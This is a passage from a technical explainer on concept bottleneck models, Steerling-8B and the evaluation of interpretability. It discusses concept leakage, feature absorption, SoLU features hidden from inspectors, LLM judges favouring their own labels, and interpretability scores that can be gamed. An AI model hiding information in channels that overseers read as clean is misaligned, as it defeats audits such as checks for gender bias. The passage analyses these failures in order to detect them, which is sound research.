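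A second 2021 experiment, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues), came closer to showing that. It used a small artificial task built from three independent quantities, in which the answer is "yes" if at least two are positive. The model had labels for only two of the three concepts.

Those two labels agree half the time, and when they do, they determine the answer. When they disagree, the answer depends on the third quantity, which is equally likely to go either way. The best possible scores from the two labels alone are therefore an accuracy of 75 percent and an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached an AUC of 0.999.

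The two variables still looked like good detectors, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98 for their own concepts. But each also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where a clean variable would have scored 0.5. When the researchers supplied labels for all three concepts, detection was nearly perfect, with AUCs of 0.9995 or better, but each variable still predicted the other two concepts with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67.

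Concepts can carry hidden information even when the concept part is trained without reference to the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. The concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. They removed every four and five from the data, so the correct concept labels were always "no" and useless for the task. A second network, given only the two predicted probabilities, still got 69 percent right.

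Training had not rewarded the concept part for helping to tell odd digits from even ones. A predicted probability depends on how close an image lies to the boundary between "four" and "not four", so it reflects the image's position as well as its class. One image may get a 0.1 percent chance of being a four and another 0.001 percent. Both are classified as "not four", but the difference is a clue to which digit each image shows.

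Even meaningless concepts leak information this way. Mahinpei and colleagues labelled images by which side of a random boundary they fell on. Using only the predicted probabilities of 100 such concepts, a model could distinguish odd digits from even ones 92 percent of the time. Good predictions from a concept layer are therefore weak evidence that its concepts are related to the task.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains how leakage can undermine interventions. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so those two concepts can't separate them. But a model can learn to rate "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs. If a person then confirms that an animal has fur by setting "fur" to 1, this erases that difference, and the model's answer may get worse even though the correction is accurate.

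Havasi and colleagues blamed leakage on two shortcomings that it helps a model get around: missing concepts and predicting each concept separately. If an animal has either fur or scales, and the model gives each a probability of 50 percent, separate predictions imply a 25 percent chance that it has both, which is impossible. Their alternative predicts concepts one after another, so that predicting fur rules out scales. They report that its concept predictions and its answers after interventions were more accurate than those of models that pass on probabilities.

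### Measuring leakage

Most measures compare what a variable reveals with what its true label reveals. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, a 2024 paper, defines leakage as the information that the predicted values $\hat c$ add about the answer $y$ once the yes-or-no concepts $c$ are known:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c)$$

$H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If the answer in the sports example is the athlete's gender, knowing that a passage is about sport leaves one bit of uncertainty. Also knowing whether the activation was 0.91 or 0.97 removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

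*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes task leakage, where a variable reveals more about the answer than its label does, from inter-concept leakage, where it reveals more about another concept than its label does. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a cruder test that doesn't require estimating information. It starts with the concepts least correlated with the answer and trains one simple classifier on their true values and another on their predicted values. If the classifier trained on predicted values performs better, the difference counts as leakage.

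These scores can be gamed too, because a model can have low leakage without using its concepts to answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of benchmarks for concept bottleneck models, computed the task leakage of four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052. A concept embedding model, which stores each concept as a list of numbers, scored 0.098, which fits the argument in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer representations tend to amplify leakage. A third design had the highest score, 0.108. An energy-based model scored only 0.002, which the paper attributes to the model predicting the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

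Wrong labels cause the opposite error. Suppose an annotator misses half of all desserts, but a model's "dessert" variable detects them all. The variable will then predict whether the next word is "cake" better than the label does, and a measure that compares the two will count the difference as leakage. With labels as rough as the ones that trained Steerling-8B, a leakage score would partly measure how much more accurate the model was than its labels.

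### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before the answer part receives it. In the sports example, 0.91 and 0.97 both become 1, which removes the code. Rounding also removes some legitimate information, since a blurred photograph with a 55 percent chance of showing wings gets the same value as a clear one. In the artificial task with a missing concept, a model restricted to true yes-or-no labels had an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.999 for the leaking model.

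Even rounded concepts can carry unintended information if they are irrelevant to the task, as *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out. A model might mark "pottery" as present whenever an athlete is a woman. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the yes-or-no labels of their 100 random concepts were enough to tell odd from even digits 78 percent of the time. A library of 33,732 concepts allows far more combinations, although a concept loss would at least penalize the model for falsely marking "pottery" as present.

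Independent training removes the reward for leaking, because the part of the model that predicts the answer learns only from true concept labels. It increases error more when the concepts are less complete. In the x-ray study, the independent model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.44, barely worse than the joint model's 0.42. With one concept, the independent model's error was 0.68 and the joint model's was 0.47. The joint model's advantage with one concept came from the leak, so whether losing that advantage is a drawback depends on whether one wanted an accurate grade or a concept that carries no hidden information.

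A side channel carries the information missing from the named concepts, so that those concepts don't have to. Havasi and colleagues added a few unlabelled yes-or-no variables and report higher accuracy with no harm to concept predictions or interventions. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, however, describes side channels as sacrificing interpretability and the ability to intervene. Zabounidis and colleagues also say that a residual introduces leakage that is bad for interpretability, though it improves performance.

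Adding an extra variable doesn't necessarily remove the hidden information from the named ones. Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabelled variable to their model with the missing concept. Across training runs, the new variable's AUC for that concept was 0.4, with a spread of 0.4, and they concluded that it didn't consistently align with the concept. But an AUC near 0 means that a variable tracks a concept in reverse, so a spread this wide suggests that the variable often did track the concept, positively in some runs and negatively in others. The two labelled variables still predicted the missing concept, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, down from about 0.75.

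Havasi and colleagues also proposed a way to find out beforehand whether a side channel is necessary. Their completeness score is the share of the available information about the answer that the concepts contain:

$$C = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

where $x$ is the input. In the artificial task, two of the three concepts supply half a bit, and the full input supplies one bit, so the score is 0.5. A model with clean concepts and no side channel can't make up the other half.

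Espinosa Zarlenga thinks this is normal and that researchers have been too hard on leakage. Few real sets of concepts are complete. If a set for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model that can use only the named concepts will struggle with reptiles. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when people correct its concepts, and he argues that developers can achieve this by also training the model to answer well when all its concepts have been corrected. Some complain that leakage stops users from reconstructing the model's reasoning, but he replies that an incomplete set of concepts already makes this impossible.

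The reply is right about how much a user can know, but it overlooks where the gap appears. If the missing information runs through a residual, the explanation can show that 30 percent of a logit came from an unnamed source. If the information runs through "sports", the explanation attributes that contribution to sports. This may not matter to a doctor who mainly wants an accurate model that accepts corrections, but it matters a great deal to an auditor checking whether gender affects a hiring decision.

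### Teacher forcing in Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B has a side channel, made up of its discovered concepts and residual, and is trained with teacher forcing, a partial form of independent training. On the steps where labels replace the predicted activations, 0.91 and 0.97 both become 1, so the difference between them can't affect the language modelling loss.

The company trained two smaller models, with about 1.5 billion parameters each, to decide how far to reduce the forcing. Both started with full forcing. In one, the share of forced steps fell to 0.5 and stayed there, and in the other it fell to 0. The two models had the same language modelling loss and the same results on both capability tests. Known concept alignment, the LLM judge's rating of how well the tokens a concept promotes fit its name, rose to about 3.7 out of 5 in the first model but levelled off near 2.6 in the second.

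Leakage could explain the difference. If the "sports" embedding also had to help with pronouns, unrelated words would appear among the tokens it promotes, and the judge would score it lower. The equal capability scores are consistent with this explanation. Leakage usually improves predictions in a strict bottleneck, but both models here had a residual that could carry the same information.

Another possible explanation is that the embeddings in the second model had less chance to learn which words go with their names. The language modelling loss can train the "sports" embedding only where training drops the residual, because on an unforced step the residual cancels out any change to the embedding before it reaches the output layer. The score stalled early rather than rising and then falling, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits leakage. Measuring the activations could distinguish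 the two, but Guide Labs reported only the alignment score.

Mid-training lowered the forcing in Steerling-8B from 0.5 to 0. The same kind of change had gone badly in the small model, but here alignment went from 3.73 to 3.77, so removing the labels late, after the embeddings had settled, didn't damage the score. The two results are compatible because the small model lost its labels early, while Steerling-8B kept them for half the steps until the end of pretraining. Mid-training also lowered the learning rate to zero and briefly rewarded concepts for promoting words typical of their labels, and either change could have kept the score from falling.

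Steerling-8B's concepts could still leak. The alignment score depends only on the embeddings, which are the same for every text, while a leak like the one in "sports" is in the activations. If the activations differ by only 0.06, a linear output layer can exploit the gap only if the embedding promotes "she" very strongly, which the judge would probably notice. But if they differ by a whole unit, a modest push toward "she" is enough, and "she" could easily rank below dozens of sporting words. Mid-training may also have encouraged leakage, because with no forcing and the residual dropped three times as often, the model's predictions depended more on its own activations.

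The other three metrics don't measure leakage either. The concept loss barely distinguishes 0.91 from 0.97. The independence loss compares supervised concepts with discovered ones and ignores what the supervised ones contain. Concept contribution can reward leakage, because information about gender that moves from the residual into the "sports" concept counts as a contribution from that concept.

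The independence loss might also help preserve a leak. Guide Labs lets the loss adjust only the discovered concepts and treats the supervised ones as fixed. If "sports" already encodes gender, the loss penalizes a discovered concept for encoding it too, but does nothing to remove gender from "sports".

A fairly simple direct test would be to collect passages that are all about sport, half of them about women, and try to predict the gender from the "sports" activations alone. Success would show that the activations carry information about gender. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers could replace all those activations with their average and see whether the model chooses pronouns less accurately.

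### Readable neurons and hidden features

Leakage hides information inside a named variable. Training for readability can also push information into places that nobody inspects. A well-known example comes from an experiment that used no concept labels.

A single unit of a neural network, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, tried to discourage this with a different activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output:

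$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. When each neuron's value is multiplied by its share, a neuron that stands out from its layer keeps most of its value, while neurons that are active together shrink. In a layer of eight neurons, a feature that puts 4 on one neuron and 0 on the rest comes out at about 3.5, while a feature that puts 2 on each of four neurons comes out at about 0.44 on each. Training therefore favors storing a feature in one neuron, where people can find it.

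People looked at the texts that most activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. The share of neurons for which they could quickly suggest a meaning rose from about 35 to about 60 percent, with little effect on the model's performance.

But the new function lowered performance when used alone, so the researchers added a step that subtracts the layer's average and divides by its standard deviation. In the example, this step turns four values of 0.44 and four of 0 into four values of 1 and four of −1. The result would be the same if the 0.44s were still 2s. So when a spread-out feature occurs by itself, the step completely undoes the penalty. Before the step, the feature is a faint pattern in which no single neuron stands out, but it reaches the next layer at full strength.

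Elhage and colleagues found some evidence that the model used this route, and warned that their method might make some features more readable by hiding others. The share of neurons that human raters found readable did rise from 35 to 60 percent, but features the raters never saw could have become harder to find at the same time.

Anthropic later gave up on this approach as a complete solution. According to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023), counterexamples persuaded the researchers that encouraging sparse activity through the architecture wouldn't prevent neurons from having several meanings, so they turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

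### Feature absorption

Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that their training loss adds a reconstruction error to a penalty on active features, and that only the reconstruction error is directly tied to the behaviour of the model under study. People add the penalty hoping that fewer active features will be easier to read.

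A text about India is also a text about Asia, so an autoencoder with a clean feature for each has to switch on both. If the "India" feature also supplies the information about Asia, one active feature gives the same reconstruction at a lower penalty. The "Asia" feature then responds to texts about Japan or Vietnam but not to texts about India. Chanin and colleagues described this in 2024 and called it feature absorption.

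Absorption produces a feature that looks right but fails without warning. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that responds to 95 percent of them and misses an arbitrary 5 percent. Someone who checked the texts that activate it most would find only words starting with S, because the errors are in texts that don't activate it. Absorption also produces a kind of leakage, because the "India" feature now carries information about Asia that, judging by its name, should be in another feature.

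To detect absorption, researchers need to know when a feature ought to be active, so they use first letters. They train a probe to recognize words starting with S, find the words that the probe gets right but the main "S" features miss, and check whether another feature supplies the missing information. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that Chanin and colleagues did this last step by removing features and observing the effect, while the later version directly measures each feature's contribution to the probe, which works more consistently across layers. *SAEBench* also counts partial absorption, because manual inspection had found cases that the original measure missed.

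Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when the penalty makes a related outcome the cheaper one. They use "absorption" for the case in which specific features merge into a general one, as when "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into "fruit". Suppose $k$ such features are active together, each differs from the shared direction by an amount $\alpha$, and each active feature costs $\lambda$. Separate features cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. One shared feature costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared feature is cheaper when

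$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three fruits and an α of 0.5, the boundary is a penalty of 0.375. At a penalty of 0.3, the total loss is 0.9 with separate features and 1.05 with a shared one, so the fruits keep separate features. At 0.5, the losses are 1.5 and 1.25, so the features merge. In artificial data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15 percent in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tried. Above the boundary, merging is the best solution to the problem the developers set, so longer training won't fix it.

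Labels give Steerling-8B's supervised concepts some protection. If the annotator marks a passage with both "Asia" and "India", leaving out "Asia" increases the model's concept loss. But the annotator assigns only a limited number of concepts to each chunk, and if it tends to drop the general label when a specific one fits, the model will learn the same omission and still score well. The discovered concepts have no labels, and at most 128 of them can be active at a token. That limit creates the same incentive to make one variable carry the information of two. Someone who names a discovered concept from the texts that activate it most could therefore be right about all of those texts and still not know where the concept fails to activate.

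## Label agreement and self-graded evaluation

Steerling-8B's supervised concepts had names before training began, but the learned variables may not match those names. Guide Labs measures the match with known concept alignment, a metric based on the words each concept makes more likely.

Multiplying the embedding $K_c$ of a supervised concept $c$ by a token's weights gives the number of logits the concept adds to that token when it is fully active. The test picks the $k$ tokens that gain most:

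$$T_k(c) = \text{TopK}(W K_c)$$

where $W$ contains the weights of every token in the vocabulary. An LLM judge receives the concept's label, its one-sentence description and the list of tokens, and rates how well they fit from 1 to 5. The score is the average rating over a random sample of concepts.

Suppose the hidden state had two entries, and "academic publishers" had the embedding (2, −1). The token "ISBN", with weights (2, −2), would gain 6 logits, "Penguin", with weights (3, 1), would gain 5, and "imprint", with weights (1, −2), would gain 4. "Breakpoints", with weights (−2, 1), would lose 5. If $k$ is 3, the judge sees "ISBN", "Penguin" and "imprint".

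The judge's instructions use the same concept as an example. In it, "Penguin", "Wiley", "ISBN", "paperback" and "imprint" all count as relevant, although none of them appears in the label, so this list should get a 5. If "Penguin" appeared with "iceberg" and "Antarctica" instead, the list should get a 1 or 2. A 3 means some tokens fit but many are off topic.

Madsen and colleagues describe a real concept, academic and commercial publishing, that promotes tokens such as "ISBN", "Publisher", "Press", "Penguin" and "978", the digits that begin most ISBNs. It also promotes "engage", which is harder to explain.

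### Why the words fit

No pretraining loss directly rewards a concept for promoting words that fit its name, but teacher forcing makes a good fit likely. When training feeds in the true labels, the model learns to predict words from them. Suppose it knew only that a passage had the label $c$. Its best prediction for each word $w$ would be the word's frequency in passages with that label, $P(w \mid c)$. If the rest of the model already accounts for the word's overall frequency, $P(w)$, the concept has to add

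$$\ln \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

to the word's logit. If "ISBN" is one token in 100,000 overall but one in 1,000 in passages about publishing, the concept should add ln 100, or about 4.6. It should add almost nothing to "the", which is about equally common everywhere.

This account is only rough, because the real model can also use the surrounding words. But it suggests that a good rating requires only that the labels pick out passages with a distinctive vocabulary and that the embedding learn that vocabulary.

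### What the word list leaves out

The list contains no information about when a concept is active. Steerling-8B stores the parameters that detect a concept separately from its embedding. If someone swapped the detectors for "dessert" and "academic publishers", the model would attribute its sentences about dessert to "academic publishers", but both concepts would keep the same alignment ratings.

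The list also omits most of what a concept does when it is active. The vocabulary has 100,281 tokens, so a judge that sees 20 of them sees about one in 5,000 and could miss a leak like the one in "sports". The list also excludes words that a concept makes less likely. For example, the publishing concept lowers the logits of "problem" and "breakpoints", which a reader would not expect from its name.

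The test is also weak because the judge sees only one label at a time. The concept library has over 3,700 concepts in analysis, geometry and algebra, and the tokens "theorem", "lemma" and "proof" would fit many of them. A stricter test would give the judge a list of tokens and ten labels, and ask which label belongs to the list. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. Shuffling the labels in the existing test would provide a baseline by showing how the judge rates concepts with the wrong labels.

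An average can also hide many badly named concepts. Steerling-8B's score of 3.77 could come from 77 percent fours and 23 percent threes, or from about 69 percent fives and 31 percent ones, in which case nearly a third of the names would be useless.

A low rating isn't always due to a flaw in the model, since a concept for an ironic tone may have no characteristic words. The curve that Madsen and colleagues fitted to their small diffusion models levels off at 3.92 even with unlimited compute, although the uncertainty range extends to 5. If the true ceiling is near 4, the labels or the judge may account for part of the one-point gap below 5.

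### One model in several roles

The judge is Mistral, which also helped to build the concept library.

| Step | What Mistral did | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Wrote free-form tags for passages | 44 million passages |
| Filtering | Scored the coherence of each group of tags | 80,000 groups |
| Naming | Wrote a label and a description for each remaining group | About 63,000 groups |
| Checking the labels | Rated how relevant tags and concepts were to passages | 38 million ratings |
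| Checking the model | Rated how well each concept's top tokens fit its label | A random sample of concepts |

Mistral also judged the steering tests. Guide Labs picked it mainly because it reliably produced tags in the right format. Phi models got stuck in loops, and Qwen2.5-7B often returned the wrong number of fields. With 44 million passages, a failure rate of 1 percent would have spoiled about 440,000 sets of tags. Reliable formatting is a good reason to choose a model for tagging, but it doesn't show that the model judges steering well.

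The judge, Mistral, also determined which groups passed the filtering step. It scored sets of ten tags from each group, and a group was kept only if it scored at least 9 out of 10 for tags from its centre, 7 for tags from its edge and 8 for tags selected at random. This removed groups whose tags had only spelling in common, such as "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar".

It also meant that the library contains only concepts that Mistral rated coherent. Suppose a group deserves a 7, but Mistral gives it a 9. Another judge would probably give the resulting concept a lower score, which would expose the error. If Mistral assesses the concept, whatever made it overrate the tags may also make it overrate the tokens.

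### Shared error and self-favouring

Two problems can arise when one model both labels the data and grades the result. The first is shared error, in which the model makes the same mistake both times. For example, "moral hazard" is a term from insurance and economics for taking more risks when someone else bears the cost. If Mistral tagged passages about moral hazard as ethics, an "ethics" concept could learn to promote the words "moral" and "hazard". When Mistral then graded the concept, both words would seem to fit its name, even though the concept is active in passages about insurance.

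A self-favouring judge rates an output higher because the judge produced it or would produce something similar. Using a different judge should remove this bias, but it removes shared errors only if the second judge doesn't make the same mistakes, and language models trained on similar text may well make them.

Bias toward a model's own output is most plausible where Mistral rated its own tags. It gave 97.5 percent of them at least a 2, which indicates some connection to the passage. In the alignment test, Mistral or another language model wrote the label, but Steerling-8B produced the tokens, so there is less for the judge to favour.

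The judge's prompt also describes the label as "human-assigned", although language models wrote all but about 126 of the 33,732 labels. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) is about how statements of authorship can bias a judge in either direction. The incorrect wording might reduce self-favouring, since it makes Mistral less likely to treat the label as its own.

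Guide Labs compared Mistral's ratings of its own tags with human ratings on samples of 50 passages. People rated the tags about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did, which is some evidence that Mistral did not inflate its ratings.

The comparison is less informative about shared error. People rated only the labels that the pipeline had assigned, so their ratings couldn't show which labels it had missed. Fifty passages with about four concepts each yield around 200 concepts, less than 1 percent of the library.

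Similar averages don't guarantee agreement on individual labels either. If Mistral gives two tags a 2 and a 4 while people give them a 4 and a 2.8, people are 0.4 points higher on average but rank the tags in the opposite order. Madsen and colleagues say that the human ratings track Mistral's, which makes such an extreme case unlikely. But these ratings measure whether a tag is relevant to a passage, not whether a list of tokens fits a name. A separate human study tested the names, but it used words typical of the labelled passages instead of the tokens that Steerling-8B promotes.

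The alignment judge's ratings do at least differ between models. They were much higher for the small model that kept half of its teacher forcing than for the one that lost it. During Steerling-8B's pretraining, the average rating rose to nearly 4 in the first third, then fell to 3.73. A judge that gave high ratings to everything with a familiar label wouldn't produce these differences.

A constant bias would also matter less for the claim that alignment improves with scale, because it would raise every model's score equally. But errors shared with the labeller could distort the trend, since a larger model may be better at learning them.

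### How much do judges favour their own text?

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models favour their own summaries of news articles, and that this tendency correlated with how well they recognized their own text. Such results are hard to interpret since, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a judge may prefer its own text simply because that text is better.

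Later studies dealt with this by looking at cases where the judge's own answer was worse. But a judge that got a question wrong may also be bad at assessing other answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took a question $x$ on which the judge's answer $o_J$ was worse than a reference answer $o_R$. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from another model, $o_K$, that was also worse than the reference. If $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the first answer of a pair, self-preference is

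$$\Delta s = s(x, o_J, o_R) - s(x, o_K, o_R)$$

On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62 percent of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 43 percent of the time. Its self-preference was therefore about 19 percentage points, less than a third of the 62 percent rate.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference remained after this correction. In the rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, the effect reversed. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles 49 percent of the time, but chose other models' inferior summaries about 67 percent of the time. This result comes from 59 summaries, and another language model decided which ones were inferior.

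Roytburg and colleagues still found self-preference in several larger models after the correction, which removed less of it on tasks with no definite answer, such as judging how helpful a reply is. Rating how well words fit a name seems closer to those tasks than to mathematics.

This result makes self-favouring look like a less serious problem for Steerling-8B, and shared error a more serious one. Judges were often wrong about questions they couldn't answer themselves, regardless of where the answers came from. Mistral is likely to have the same difficulty with specialized concepts. The library has over 660 concepts in atomic and molecular physics alone, and if Mistral tagged the passages about them badly, it is probably also a poor judge of the tokens that Steerling-8B learned from those passages.

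### Preference leakage

Steerling-8B learned from labels that ultimately came from Mistral, though it isn't a copy of Mistral. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a similar arrangement, in which a judge favours a student model that learned from data produced by the judge or a related model.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a small model, the "student", was trained on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two sets of questions. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's 60 percent of the time, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student only 40 percent of the time. The average is 50 percent, so GPT-4o's figure is 20 percent above it. Gemini picks its own student the other 60 percent of the time, which is also 20 percent above the average for that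 student. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two results, or 20 percent.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the actual score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6 percent. Li and colleagues then varied how the model that generated the data was related to the judge.

| Relation between data generator and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| Generator learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
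| Generator learned from the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Putting another model between the judge and the student hardly reduced the effect. This is relevant because Steerling-8B learned from Mistral's tags only indirectly, through the smaller annotator.

However, these students learned to imitate whole answers, including their style. When Li and colleagues rewrote the students' answers to remove stylistic traits, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. A list of tokens has hardly any style, so style can have little effect on scores in the alignment test.

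Another of their experiments is closer to the situation of Steerling-8B, which learned from labels, a kind of judgement. In that experiment, the student learned from the generator's judgements of which of two answers was better, rather than by imitating the generator's own answers. The score was only 5.2 percent, which suggests that a student picks up less of the generator's taste from its judgements than from its answers.

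Hiding the source of a text probably wouldn't remove the bias, because a judge can evidently respond to a student's traits without identifying the student. The judges were no better than chance at recognizing their own students, although a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82 percent of the time.

The score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero. Because the score compares the two judges with each other, this might mean either that neither model favoured its own student or that both overrated the same student by the same amount.

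The same limitation would apply if Guide Labs had a second language model rate Steerling-8B's token lists. The test would be easy and worthwhile, because a large drop from 3.77 would indicate that Mistral's ratings were too high. If the ratings stayed the same, self-favouring would be unlikely, but both models could still be wrong about what "moral hazard" means.

### Training on the agreement score

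Guide Labs kept the judge's alignment ratings out of its pretraining losses. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead included a language model's assessment of their concepts in the loss. Their system, ECO-Concept, classifies texts such as beer and hotel reviews using 20 concepts it discovers without labels.

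For each concept, the system gives every word an attention value between 0 and 1 and adds up these values over the text. The final classifier receives only the 20 totals. The first stage of training rewards accurate classification, concepts that are consistent across texts, and concepts that differ from one another.

In the second stage, GPT-4o looks at the ten texts where a concept is strongest and writes a description of it. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, uses the description to mark the relevant words in other texts, also on a scale from 0 to 1. If people could easily understand the concept, the marks should resemble its attention values. The loss penalizes the difference:

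$$L_{\text{com}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \beta_m \, \overline{\lVert A_m - S_m \rVert^2}$$

$A_m$ contains the attention values of concept $m$, $S_m$ contains the marks, and the bar means an average over texts. $M$ is the number of concepts. The weight $\beta_m$ is larger for concepts that matter more to the classifier.

Suppose a concept gives "clear" an attention of 0.8, "golden" 0.6 and "this" 0.5. GPT-4o describes the concept as the beer's appearance, and GPT-4o mini marks the words 1, 1 and 0. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.25, for a total of 0.45. Training then raises the attention on "clear" and "golden" and lowers it on "this". If GPT-4o finds no meaning in a concept, all its marks are set to 0, so training lowers its attention on every word. The process repeats with new descriptions until they stop changing, which took at most three rounds.

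Sun and colleagues adapted this loss from the usual test of labels for neurons and features, in which a language model uses the label to predict where the neuron or feature is active. That test checks only when a variable is active, while known concept alignment checks only what the variable does to the output. The two methods complement each other, since a concept that responded to talk of publishers but promoted "iceberg" would pass the first test and fail the second.

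On all seven data sets, ECO-Concept was at least as accurate as an ordinary classifier built on the same text encoder. On three measures of how comprehensible its concepts were, it beat three competing methods in 19 of 21 comparisons. The clearest exception was a data set of tweets, where ECO-Concept scored 0.60 on one measure and a competitor scored 0.80.

A lower comprehensibility loss is hard to interpret on its own because the loss can fall for different reasons. The attention may move to words that fit a sensible description, which is the intended result, but the loss can also fall because a concept becomes less active. Suppose a text has 100 words and GPT-4o mini marks three of them with a 1. A concept that gives every word 0.2 has a loss of 5.8 before weighting, while one that gives every word 0 has a loss of 3. The classification loss limits this effect, since the classifier needs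 some concepts to be active, but it doesn't stop concepts that hardly affect accuracy from becoming inactive.

The loss also allows concept leakage. The attention on "clear" could be 0.9 in favourable reviews and 0.8 in unfavourable ones, and both are close to a mark of 1.

After this training, agreement with GPT-4o mini mostly shows that the model learned its training objective. A model from another developer would be a better judge, because Li and colleagues found some leakage even between different models in the same series.

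Sun and colleagues tested whether people could predict the classifier's output from its explanations, and report that their human studies favoured ECO-Concept. They also compared the language models' assessments of comprehensibility with people's. The system never trained on people's answers, so these checks give better evidence than the loss does that the concepts became easier to understand.

### Scores that need no judge

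Some interpretability losses avoid a judge altogether. Debot and Marra's loss for side channels compares the model's prediction $p$ with the prediction $\bar p$ that it makes without side-channel information. Written as a quantity to minimize, their objective is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid c, x) - \alpha \log p(c \mid x) + \beta\,\text{DIV}(p, \bar p)$$

The first two terms reward correct answers and correct concepts, and DIV measures how far apart the two predictions are. One option for DIV is total variation distance. If the only possible answers are "young" and "not young", and the model gives "young" a probability of 90 percent with the side channel and 70 percent without it, the distance is 0.2.

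The last term doesn't use labellers' opinions, so a mistaken labeller can't distort it. But it measures only whether the prediction depends on the side channel, so swapping the names "Gray Hair" and "Eyeglasses" in a model wouldn't change its value.

Scores for monosemanticity, the property of responding to only one concept, have a similar limitation. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) described it as unclear whether monosemanticity had a ground truth or an objective that training could optimize. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a score for individual neurons and found in a large study that the score agreed with people's perception.

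That score relies on a separate embedding model to compare inputs. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither an embedding model nor concept labels, and tracks it during training. The paper uses the score for measurement, but a developer who kept the checkpoint with the highest score would be using it as a mild training target.

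The newer score uses no labels, so a labeller's mistakes can't affect it, but it also can't detect a wrong label. For example, a feature that responded only to penguins would be perfectly monosemantic even if it were labelled "academic publishers".

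## Tests of what training did not target

A feature labeled "academic publishers" can respond only to penguins, and the error can go unnoticed until someone tests the feature on text about publishing. A test can expose such an error if it uses something that was not used to train the model or choose its labels. Developers usually hold out text, but they can also hold out data sources, annotators, concepts or a whole type of measurement.

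### What developers can hold out

| Held out | Example with the concept "dessert" | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | New pages from the same websites, with labels from the same annotator | Fit to the labels on new text |
| Data sources | Novels, for a model trained on web pages | Fit to the labels on new kinds of text |
| Annotators | People label the passages instead of a language model | Agreement with people |
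| Concepts | Developers leave "dessert" out of the training labels and look for a variable that detects it anyway | The same claims, for concepts without labels |
| Kinds of measurement | Testers switch "dessert" on and read what the model writes | Causal use, or people's ability to predict the model if the test measures that |

Steerling-8B's concept loss is tested on new text, with everything else unchanged from training. Its alignment score is a different kind of measurement, but the model that acts as judge also named the concepts.

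Holding out several things at once makes a good result more convincing but a bad one harder to explain. If a "dessert" variable does badly on novels labelled by people, the cause could be either the novels or the human labels. Testers would have to change one at a time to find out which.

### How repeated use wears out a held-out set

Held-out data becomes less reliable each time developers base a decision on it. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random yes-or-no label, and held out half. Because the labels were random, no classifier could be expected to exceed 50 percent accuracy on new examples.

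An analyst then kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, by at least one standard deviation, and predicted the label by giving each one a vote. With 500 variables, this classifier was over 63 percent accurate on both the training half and the held-out half.

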